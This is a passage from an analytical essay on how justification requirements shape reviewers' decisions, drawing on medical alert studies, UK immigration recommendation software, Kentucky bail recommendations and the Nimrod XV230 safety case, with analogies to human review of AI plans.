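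This trial comes closer than the antibiotic one to isolating the effect of asking for a reason, because the control doctors saw the same guideline. But opioid prescribing had already fallen far below the 15–20% that the researchers expected, which left little room for any intervention to lower it further, so it would be wrong to attribute the weaker result to the missing default line.

Across all four groups, doctors went ahead with the prescription 88% of the time after the alert appeared. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the doctors had decided before they started typing the order. By then they might also have told the patient what to expect, which would be awkward to take back. Most of a prompt's benefit may therefore come from doctors who remember it while talking with the patient and never place the order.

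A trial with results due by mid-2027 combines similar prompts with a machine-learning model. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates each week how likely a patient is to overdose within three months. Some doctors see only a flag on the records of high-risk patients. Others see the flag and are also asked for a reason when they take a risky step, such as prescribing a high dose or combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine sedative. A third group gets neither. Comparing the first two groups should show whether the prompts have any effect beyond that of the AI warning.

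The trial may not show whether the written reasons have an effect. Doctors who receive the prompts for written reasons also receive one that offers to order naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and that prompt doesn't require a reason. In planning the trial, the researchers assumed that the flag and prompts together would raise the share of patients with naloxone from 12% to 20.7%, but would raise the share without a high opioid dose only from 90% to 92.7%. Typing a reason stops the request for three months, whereas a doctor who dismisses it will see it again at the next relevant visit. This could encourage boilerplate, because unless somebody reads the entries, typing a single letter is the quickest way to stop the request.

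### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have much longer experience with software that checks each prescription for problems such as allergies, wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, and alerts the doctor when it finds one. Doctors can usually override an alert, but the software often asks them to give a reason.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues counted 4,446,730 alerts in two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017 (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, 2022). Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Each time, the software prompted them to choose a reason from a menu and then offered a free-text field.

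The most common choice, at 43% of overrides, was "Physician Approved Override", which is boilerplate that gives no reason beyond the physician's approval. In another 38% of cases, the entry was "No Overridden Reason Selected". Doctors typed something in only 0.3% of cases, or 13,461 times, and 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Many of the rest were not much more informative, such as "allowed by doctor".

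Most of these overrides may still have been right. Nearly 80% of the alerts warned that the patient was already getting the same drug, and the software could raise several when a doctor combined tablets of different strengths to make one dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Two pharmacists examined 307 overrides in detail and judged 79% of them appropriate. (They took similar numbers from most types of alert, so this isn't the rate for the hospitals as a whole.) They approved of overrides least often for allergy alerts, at 62% for one type and 43% for another. A doctor who has learned to click through hundreds of pointless warnings can easily click through one about an allergy, and the entry "Physician Approved Override" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

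Better alerts reduce the problem but don't remove it. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices around Boston, where specialists had spent years removing unhelpful warnings about drug interactions. Doctors there accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, 496 in total, and judged about a third inappropriate. Some of these exposed patients to a sudden drop in blood pressure or a dangerous heart rhythm. Since the sample came from the most frequent overriders, the share of inappropriate overrides is probably lower among other doctors.

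Prescribers chose from a short menu here too. The most common reason, at 44%, was "will monitor as recommended", which sounds much more responsible than anything on the Riyadh menu. The researchers checked 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with this reason and found that the promised monitoring had followed in only 43 (36%). Prescribers who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases.

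The prescribers may have been sincere when they chose a reason, or they may have picked whichever answer would let them carry on. Slight and colleagues suggest the latter for prescribers who said that a patient had already tolerated a drug combination when nothing in the record supported this. Either way, anyone reading the list of reasons would have thought the patients much safer than they were.

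Decisions left unexplained were often defensible, even though polished explanations often had little substance. Prescribers chose "other" 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of those cases. When the researchers read the charts, they found a possible reason for 70 of the 80.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that the same phrases, "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before", were the most common reasons for overriding alerts. The share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Stock reasons don't help anyone tell good decisions from bad ones when they accompany both.

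### Why the antibiotic prompt did better

The table compares the antibiotic trial with the two studies of drug-safety alerts.

| | Antibiotic trial | Riyadh hospitals | Boston practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About one relevant order a month per doctor at first | 38 alerts per 100 drugs ordered for outpatients, 323 per 100 for inpatients | About five interaction alerts a year per prescriber |
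| Way to answer | Free text, or a default line in the record | Menu, then optional free text | Menu, with free text for "other" |
| Safer choice | Nearly always no antibiotic | Often none, because the order was fine | Sometimes another drug, a lower dose or extra tests |

The number of alerts is the most obvious difference. The 248 clinicians in the antibiotic trial had about four relevant visits a month each, and at first they prescribed an antibiotic at roughly one of them. They may also have seen the prompt for a few other diagnoses. A doctor who is asked for a reason this rarely has time to think about it. In Riyadh, spending one minute on a reason for each override would have taken about 70,000 hours. That is more than anyone could reasonably expect of doctors, and an organisation that asks for so many reasons should expect boilerplate.

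The Boston prescribers saw few interaction alerts and still gave reasons that often turned out to be untrue, so the volume of alerts isn't the whole explanation. They did see other types of alert, though, and each prescriber in the sample had received at least 20 about interactions. Menus probably contributed, because a menu supplies an acceptable reason to someone who doesn't have one, and choosing a false reason takes no more effort than choosing a true one. A doctor given an empty box at least has to think of something. Menus save time and make reasons easy to count, but the count isn't very useful if people choose their answers for convenience.

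The Riyadh entries show that requiring free text doesn't guarantee thought either. A doctor who types "CCCC" clearly doesn't expect anybody to read it. Doctors in the antibiotic trial knew that the next colleague to open the record might see their reason, or see that they hadn't given one. Colleagues may not have actually read these entries, though, and the trial's effect may have depended on doctors continuing to believe that they did.

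The last difference is that doctors in the antibiotic trial had an easy alternative. If a patient has a cold, not prescribing an antibiotic is safe and medically correct, and the only real drawback is that the patient may be disappointed. A doctor who receives a false alarm about warfarin has nothing better to switch to, so the request for a reason can only cause delay. Drug interactions fall somewhere in between, because cancelling the order might leave the patient without a treatment they need.

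Reviewers of AI plans may face any of these situations. If a company asks for a typed reason whenever a plan would delete data without a tested backup, the request will be rare and the reviewer will have an obvious alternative, testing the backup first. If the company asks for a reason at every step that changes a file, it will probably get entries like those in Riyadh.

The Boston study also suggests making stock reasons checkable. When a doctor gives the reason "will monitor as recommended," software could look for a test order two or three weeks later, whereas "Physician Approved Override" makes no claim that could be checked. Similarly, if a reviewer approves a plan on the condition that somebody will watch the error rate overnight, the company could make that a task and record whether anyone completed it.

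### Reflection, effort or reputation

The antibiotic prompt clearly changed what doctors did, but the trial can't show whether it made them think. In their plan for the trial, Persell and colleagues list several ways the prompt might work. It signals that an antibiotic is not the recommended choice, and it exposes the decision to colleagues. It also makes not prescribing the default, which saves effort and may feel safer, since people tend to regret harm from acting more than harm from not acting. The researchers expected all of these to contribute, but the prompt combined them, so the trial can't separate their effects.

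Effort alone is an unlikely explanation, because doctors didn't have to type anything. They could leave the box empty and accept the line about having given no justification. The prompt therefore offered a choice between a little work and a little embarrassment, and doctors could avoid both by cancelling the order. (The next section looks at what happens when only one answer requires work.)

The case for reputation is stronger. Peer comparison e-mails didn't require doctors to give reasons, yet they reduced prescribing by about as much as the justification prompt did, and the reduction lasted longer. In the pilot, doctors with no intervention also cut their prescribing once they knew researchers were watching. These results show that concern for reputation can be enough to reduce prescribing, but not that it was the main reason the justification prompt worked.

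Reflection is also a plausible explanation. A doctor who starts to type "patient wants antibiotics" may notice that this isn't a medical reason, much as Liu's judges may have noticed that disliking a defendant wasn't a legal one. But the researchers measured only prescriptions, and each of these mechanisms would reduce them. Prescribing rose again after the trial, but that doesn't show which mechanism was responsible, because removing the prompt removed the reminder to think as well as the effort and the embarrassment.

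An experiment could separate these explanations by including patients who need antibiotics and asking for reasons for them too. If the prompt works through effort or embarrassment, doctors should prescribe less to both kinds of patient. If it makes them think, they should prescribe less mainly to those with colds. Some doctors could also type their reasons into a box that nobody else would see, which would remove the concern for reputation but keep the writing. Researchers would probably have to use written case descriptions, since discouraging doctors from treating real bacterial infections could hurt people.

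For antibiotics the answer hardly matters, because the guideline is nearly always right about colds and any pressure to follow it will help patients. The answer matters much more when a reviewer has to decide whether an unfamiliar plan is sound. The reviewer has no guideline that gives the correct decision in advance, so pressure towards one decision will help only if that decision is usually right.

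## Reasons required only for disagreement: UK immigration cases and Kentucky bail

Doctors in the antibiotic trial had to explain themselves only when they departed from a guideline, and the guideline was nearly always right about colds. Some public bodies, including UK immigration enforcement and Kentucky bail courts, have similarly required officials to give a reason for rejecting a computer's recommendation but not for accepting it. These recommendations are much less certain to be right than the guideline was.

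### How caseworkers accept or reject a recommendation

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases staff should act on next. IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude people according to set conditions, and ranks the results by priority. It is much simpler than a modern AI model, but a caseworker reviewing its recommendation faces much the same choice as someone reviewing an AI plan.

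The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for teams that deal with people who have to report to the immigration authorities, describes the steps:

1. The caseworker selects a region, searches for tasks and opens a recommended case.
2. They read the information in IPIC. They must also check the main casework systems, especially the notes, before deciding.
3. They choose to accept the recommendation, reject it or place it on hold.
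4. To accept, they press "confirm". They then have to book the action in the main casework system.
5. To reject, they tick at least one reason on a list. If none fits, they tick "reason not listed" and explain why the rejection is necessary.

Placing a case on hold works like rejecting it. In most cases, a caseworker can reject a recommendation by ticking a reason, without writing anything. The guide calls a written explanation "desirable" whichever reason the caseworker ticks, but the screen labels the box "optional". Other teams' guides may be stricter. Accepting a recommendation doesn't require even a tick, so an auditor who looked at an accepted case in IPIC would not learn why the caseworker thought the action was appropriate.

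Accepting takes some effort, because booking the action may well take longer than ticking a box. But caseworkers probably see booking actions as part of their ordinary job, and may see having to defend a rejection differently.

### The complaint about "design nudges"

On 18 August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained about IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law. The complaint also covers a tool that helps officials decide whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. According to Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the Home Office lacks a clear legal basis for the tools, collects too much data and doesn't tell migrants enough about how it uses that data.

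The complaint also alleges that "design nudges" push caseworkers towards accepting recommendations. For example, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, caseworkers have to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting it, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law. In an earlier analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*, the group asked what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations when accepting is so much less work.

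The time limits could lead to more rejections or more acceptances. Caseworkers who know they can undo a rejection risk less by rejecting, so they should be more willing to do it. But once the shorter deadline has passed, caseworkers who change their minds can still turn a rejection into an acceptance, though not an acceptance into a rejection. Which effect is larger depends on how often caseworkers return to old cases, and nobody outside the Home Office seems to know that.

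The Home Office had described the tool differently in a dispute over access to documents, which the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) settled nine months before the complaint. The Home Office said that staff review all IPIC's recommendations wherever a decision would affect an irregular migrant, that it encourages them to reject inappropriate ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because somebody still has to enter it in the main casework system. It also said that IPIC only suggests which case to deal with next, and never whether to grant an application or bail.

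Privacy International argues that the tool's role is less limited than the Home Office says, because the training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents and didn't examine how carefully caseworkers review recommendations. The extra step after acceptance is also a weak safeguard if the same caseworker just copies the accepted recommendation into the other system.

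The ICO does not appear to have ruled on the 2025 complaint by early December 2026. The Home Office was apparently still using IPIC in October 2026, when *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, listed it among the government's immigration tools.

The ICO did reprimand the Home Office in November 2026, but over a different system, a border watch list called Helios. The case shows how hard it can become to disagree with a computer. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time. After Helios replaced it in October 2024, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and staff had no dedicated way to report a mistake. Managers had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports,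 which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. The number of reported errors would therefore have made Helios look more accurate than it was.

No published figures appear to show how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations, or how much the rule about reasons affects this. The Home Office told the ICO that it checks random samples of its data and business rules every year, but those checks don't test the caseworkers. IPIC already sorts cases by region, so the Home Office could fairly easily require a reason for acceptance in some randomly chosen regions and compare them with the rest. To find out whether decisions had improved, experienced staff would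 then need to re-examine a sample of accepted and rejected cases without knowing the original decisions.

### How one-sided reasons move the threshold

Even without figures, a simple model can show which way such a rule should push. Suppose a reviewer chooses whichever answer is likely to cost them less, with all costs measured in minutes of trouble:

- *q* is the chance, in the reviewer's judgment, that the plan is flawed.
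- *L* is the cost to the reviewer of approving a flawed plan.
- *D* is the cost to the reviewer of rejecting a sound plan.
- *r* is the cost of writing reasons for a rejection.
- *a* is the cost of writing reasons for an approval.

Approving has an expected cost of *qL* + *a*, because the reviewer gets into trouble only if the plan is flawed. Rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*D* + *r*. The reviewer rejects when approving would cost more:

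*qL* + *a* > (1 − *q*)*D* + *r*

Collecting the terms with *q* on one side gives the threshold:

*q* > (*D* + *r* − *a*) / (*L* + *D*)

Suppose *L* is 60 and *D* is 20. If reasons take the same time to write for both answers, the reviewer rejects any plan with more than a 25% chance of being flawed. If reasons take 10 minutes, this threshold rises to 37.5% when only rejections need them and falls to 12.5% when only approvals do.

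Suppose a reviewer has 100 plans and gives 60 of them a 5% chance of being flawed, 20 a 15% chance, 10 a 30% chance and the last 10 a 70% chance. If these estimates are accurate, 16 of the plans are flawed.

| Reasons required for | Threshold | Plans rejected | Flawed plans caught (of 16) | Sound plans blocked (of 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers, or neither | 25% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Rejection only | 37.5% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
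| Approval only | 12.5% | 40 | 13 | 27 |

The reviewer has the same estimates in every row, so is equally able to tell flawed plans from sound ones. When reasons are required only for approval, the reviewer catches almost twice as many flawed plans as when they are required only for rejection, but blocks nine times as many sound ones.

Equal requirements cancel out, because *r* − *a* is zero, so they can improve decisions only by giving the reviewer a better estimate of *q*. Suppose that writing reasons makes the reviewer examine the ten plans in the 30% group closely enough to find the three flawed ones. The reviewer then rejects those three and approves the other seven. They still catch ten flawed plans in total but block only three sound ones, instead of ten. But spending ten minutes writing reasons for each of 100 plans takes nearly 17 hours.

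The shift in the threshold is (*r* − *a*)/(*L* + *D*), so the same form has a larger effect on reviewers who have less at stake. *L* measures the loss to the reviewer, not to whoever the plan might harm. If colleagues trace only one flawed approval in ten back to the person who approved it, *L* falls from 60 to 6 on average. A reviewer who has to spend ten minutes justifying a rejection would then approve even a plan they knew to be flawed, because they would lose 6 by approving it and 10 by rejecting it. This happens whenever *r* − *a* is greater than *L*. If *a* − *r* is greater than *D*, the reviewer will instead reject even plans they know to be sound.

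*L* may well be low for caseworkers who use IPIC. Privacy International says that migrants aren't told how the tool contributed to decisions about them, so it's hard for them to complain that a caseworker accepted a bad recommendation. But ticking a reason takes only seconds, so *r* is usually low as well. The rule might matter most when none of the listed reasons fits and the caseworker has to write an explanation. Unfortunately, these are likely to be unusual cases, which general business rules are also more likely to get wrong.

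Requiring reasons only for rejection can also discourage reviewers from looking for flaws. Suppose a ten-minute check would reveal for certain whether a plan is flawed, and the reviewer puts the chance of a flaw at 18%. Without the check, they would approve the plan and lose an average of 0.18 × 60 = 10.8 minutes, so the check is just worth making. But if a rejection takes ten minutes to write up, finding a flaw saves the reviewer only 50 minutes instead of 60. The check is then worth 0.18 × 50 = 9 minutes, so they skip it and approve the plan. In this example, the requirement makes the reviewer less discerning as well as more likely to approve.

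Real officials don't make these calculations, and a conscientious one will give serious weight to harm to other people even if nobody would ever blame them for it. In the model, writing is also only a chore. If managers read the reasons, requiring them only for rejections means that managers read only about rejections. Caseworkers may then come to expect questions about the recommendations they reject and none about the ones they accept, which gives them another reason to accept.

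### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky provides a large real-world test of a similar rule. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. By 2011, judges could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could still set it, but they had to give a reason.

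Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. She used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because they received no recommendation against money bail. Relative to that group, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 50%. (A share of 30%, for example, would have become 45%.) Among moderate-risk defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, the rise was about 40%.

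The recommendation may not explain all of this, because the law also required judges to consider the algorithm's predictions, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, she concluded that the recommendations themselves had increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. She also looked at defendants with minor charges and no risk factors. Judges could tell without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

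The predictions hadn't changed, so the recommendations should have had no effect if they only informed judges about risk. Albright attributes their effect to reduced liability for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. Before the recommendations existed, the judge would have taken all the blame.

Sharing the blame lowers *L*, the loss from following a recommendation that turns out badly, while the duty to give a reason raises *r*. Both make judges less willing to depart from the recommendation, and they can do so by the same amount. With *D* at 20, reducing *L* from 60 to about 33 raises the threshold from 25% to 37.5%, just as ten minutes of writing did. Because the recommendation and the duty were introduced together, researchers can't tell from the increase in lenient decisions how much each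 contributed. They could learn more from a state that introduced recommendations without asking for reasons. They could also compare different charges, since sharing the blame should matter most where a mistake would attract press coverage, whereas a short reason takes about as long to write in every case.

Judges nevertheless kept overriding the recommendations. Legal scholar Megan Stevenson's study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released. The change also faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. One possible explanation is that giving a reason becomes easier with practice. A judge who has found that "flight risk" is an acceptable reason can reuse it, so *r* falls almost to zero while the fear of releasing a dangerous person remains.

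Other evidence suggests that even mistaken recommendations influence officials. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, where calculation errors made some recommendations too high or too low and affected the sentences judges imposed. She also cites Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency's algorithm stopped recommending release. The agency changed the algorithm's predictions at the same time, so this result is harder to interpret.

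Following Kentucky's recommendations more often wasn't necessarily a mistake, even though Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased. Judges had probably been setting money bail too readily from the start, because they may read in the newspaper about a dangerous person they released but rarely hear that a harmless person they kept in jail would have behaved well. That makes *D* very low for the judge, though the defendant may lose a job or a home. A rule that made it harder to set money bail worked against this imbalance.

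The rule in IPIC probably does the opposite. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation for enforcement has little to fear from the person affected, and having to explain only rejections pushes them further towards accepting. Before requiring reasons for only one kind of decision, designers should therefore ask which mistake reviewers already have too little reason to avoid.

### When rejecting an answer means correcting it

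The Kentucky study can't separate the effect of the burden of objecting from the law's other effects. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues, tested the effect of such a burden more directly in a randomised experiment, although participants didn't have to give reasons. In the experiment, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some had to correct any suggestion they flagged as wrong, while others only had to flag it.

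Participants who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions, as the formula predicts when objecting takes more work than agreeing. They may have noticed errors and let them pass, or stopped looking because finding an error only created work.

Correcting an answer is harder than explaining an objection, since a person can see that a figure must be wrong without knowing the right one. The result therefore doesn't show how much having to write a reason would discourage people. It is more relevant to organisations that expect anyone who rejects a plan to propose a better one. That rule could easily stop a reviewer from reporting a missing backup because they don't know how to redesign the transfer. It would be safer to let reviewers flag a problem in a few words and have someone else work out the solution.

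Participants' attitudes to AI also predicted their performance in the experiment better than any other factor measured. Sceptical participants caught errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. In the formula, a sceptic starts with a higher *q*, so a given obstacle is less likely to stop them from objecting. An organisation whose reviewers mostly like the AI system should therefore be especially careful about making it harder to object.

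### What the law requires of human reviewers

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, restricts significant decisions that organisations make about people by automated means alone. Privacy International's complaint relies on Article 22, which gave people a right not to be subject to such decisions except in limited circumstances. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with more permissive rules, but these still depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. If nobody was, the organisation generally has to tell the people affected about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules are stricter where the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health information.

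Neither version requires a reviewer to write down reasons for approving a recommendation. The ICO's guidance on AI comes closer, because under it decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. A caseworker's written reasons for accepting a recommendation could help to show that assessment, but a record of "confirm" shows only that someone pressed a button. An organisation that collects reasons only for rejections will therefore have the least evidence about the decisions most likely to be rubber-stamped.

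The Home Office could also argue that the restrictions do not apply, because they cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It maintains that IPIC merely suggests which case to look at next. If that is right, accepting a recommendation may not be such a decision. The ICO would have to consider what usually happens to people after a caseworker accepts one, and in particular whether anyone looks at the case afresh.

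Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to the Home Office's work in the UK, but it sets out more of what reviewers need. A company that provides a high-risk AI system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions include some policing and border uses.

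Article 14 doesn't require reasons for approval either. It doesn't expressly forbid asking for reasons only for overrides, although a regulator could argue that a sufficiently burdensome form leaves reviewers unable to override the system in practice. The two-person rule requires verification but no explanation, so two hurried officials could comply by each pressing "confirm".

Article 86 of the same Act gives some people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This could oblige it to explain an approval, but only if the person asks, and usually after everyone involved has committed to the decision. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people who have already committed mostly look for arguments to justify what they have done. A reviewer who expects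 such requests might think harder before deciding, but probably only if requests are common enough to worry about.

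## A written case that many people signed: the Nimrod aircraft

Caseworkers using IPIC and judges in Kentucky could follow a recommendation without saying why, but the UK's armed forces require whoever is responsible for an aircraft type to argue in writing that it is safe to fly. For the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft, preparing this argument took four years, and two organisations signed off the manufacturer's work. The argument still contained several plain errors about the compartment where a fire started on Nimrod XV230 in September 2006. The fire destroyed the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board.

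### What a safety case is

Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For example, the claim that a fire in one compartment won't destroy an aircraft might depend on three smaller claims: fuel rarely leaks there, nothing there is hot enough to light it, and a suppression system would put out any fire. Each needs its own evidence, such as leak records or test results. If any evidence turns out to be false, a reader can trace which conclusions depended on it.

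Safety cases began in the UK's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Their use spread after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulators had often responded to accidents by writing detailed rules, which quickly went out of date. A safety case requires the operator to find the hazards and show how it controls them. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, wanted the operator to use the safety case to demonstrate safety "to itself" as well as to the regulator. Organisations often rely on safety cases when they decide whether to build, buy or license something, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Safety cases are therefore very demanding justification requirements for approval.

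### Three organisations and one document

The Nimrod was derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 entered service in 1969. Safety cases became compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. After the accident, the defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate its wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

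| Organisation | Role | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Drew up the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and gave the impression that the work was complete |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Managed the work and completed the third phase | Delegated it to a relatively junior person, and did not read BAE's reports carefully |
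| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports |

Each organisation left checks to the others. BAE attached vague recommendations for "further work" to many of the open hazards, which left its customer to assess them, but Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards were open. The ministry's team trusted the manufacturer to know its own aircraft. The team also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, at the meetings, although it had never properly appointed one to audit the safety case. QinetiQ had not clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. Anyone who later saw QinetiQ's approval could reasonably have assumed that an outsider had examined the work.

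Extra signatures can make a review worse. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 50% of the serious flaws, together they miss about 13%. If each reads less carefully because two others are also checking, and catches only 10%, together they miss about 73%, which is more than the 50% that one careful reviewer would miss.

In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that the final sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He had recommended using PowerPoint less because it led audiences "to watch rather than think".

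The people involved also widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed, which is a large-scale example of bolstering.

Thirty years of flying is some evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but it is weaker than it sounds. A fleet that has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire could still, by the usual statistical standard, have an average rate of one such fire every 100,000 hours. The Nimrod and its use had also changed. British Aerospace fitted the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF began to use the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. The early years were therefore little guide to the risks of refuelling an old Nimrod in 2006.

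### One hazard, from the document to the accident

BAE listed the hazard that most likely destroyed XV230 as H73. It concerned a compartment next to the aircraft's No. 7 fuel tank, where a pipe called the cross-feed duct ran close to fuel pipes and carried air at about 400 degrees. The duct let crews restart an engine in flight with hot air from another engine, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers.

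The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, compares what the safety case claimed about this compartment with the actual aircraft:

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fires protected the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| Crews used the duct only to start the engines | Hot air routinely flowed through it during flight to supply extra air conditioning |
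| The duct had insulation, so its surface was cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, couplings were leaking about once a fortnight |

The safety case also missed a way for fuel to get into the compartment. During refuelling, fuel could overflow from a valve just in front of the compartment, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in through the joints. Earlier flights had shown that this could happen.

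These mistakes all made a fire look less likely, and their effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the authors thought leaks were 100 times rarer than they were, that the duct was hot for only a fiftieth of each flight, and that the suppression system would stop nine fires in ten. Their estimate of the risk would then be 50,000 times too low.

BAE left H73 open and unclassified, so the ministry's team had to rate it. The team rated it "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. The team's leader later told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and could have identified the fault, Army Technology reported. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been a "wake up call".

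On 2 September 2006, XV230 finished refuelling in mid-air over southern Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave describes what followed in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds the crew received fire and smoke warnings. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar, but they had no way to reach the fire or put it out. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet.

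Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was the next most likely source. In his speeches he calls the accident a purely technical failure, but the Military Aviation Authority disagrees. If the fuel did overflow, the valve and the duct were both working as designed, so mechanics looking for broken parts would have found nothing wrong. Someone had to notice that the two working parts were dangerous together, which is the kind of problem a safety case is meant to reveal.

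People who flew or maintained the Nimrod could easily have corrected the claim about engine starts. But none of the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE site.

The claims in the table were specific enough to check, unlike boilerplate such as "Physician Approved Override" on a drug alert. Their specificity made them more persuasive to anyone who didn't check them. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the nonexistent suppression system could also have discouraged people from thinking further about fire.

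The accident had other causes besides the document. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and the part of the ministry responsible for equipment was under pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave still concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he blamed its structure, culture and procedures rather than indifference. BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

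### Haddon-Cave's "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the procedure rather than whether the argument was right.

He recommended keeping safety cases but changing them substantially:

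- The armed forces and their regulator should write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.
- Each aircraft type should have a single concise case, kept up to date throughout its life and backed by a single list of risks.
- The new name should be "risk case", because the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.
- They should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

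Changing the name also changes the task. An engineer who has to show that a duct is safe may write that it has insulation, while one who has to describe how it could start a fire is more likely to look for gaps in the insulation. Shorter documents would help because a mechanic is far more likely to read ten pages than a thousand. They wouldn't have kept out any of the false claims in the table, though, because each fits on one line.

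The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and created the Military Aviation Authority in response to the accident. However, the authority still uses the name "safety case" in its manual and still defines it as an argument that the system is safe. It also acknowledges there that too many of these cases have been just collections of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting it. The authority evidently found this hard to change.

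### Whether the method or its use was at fault

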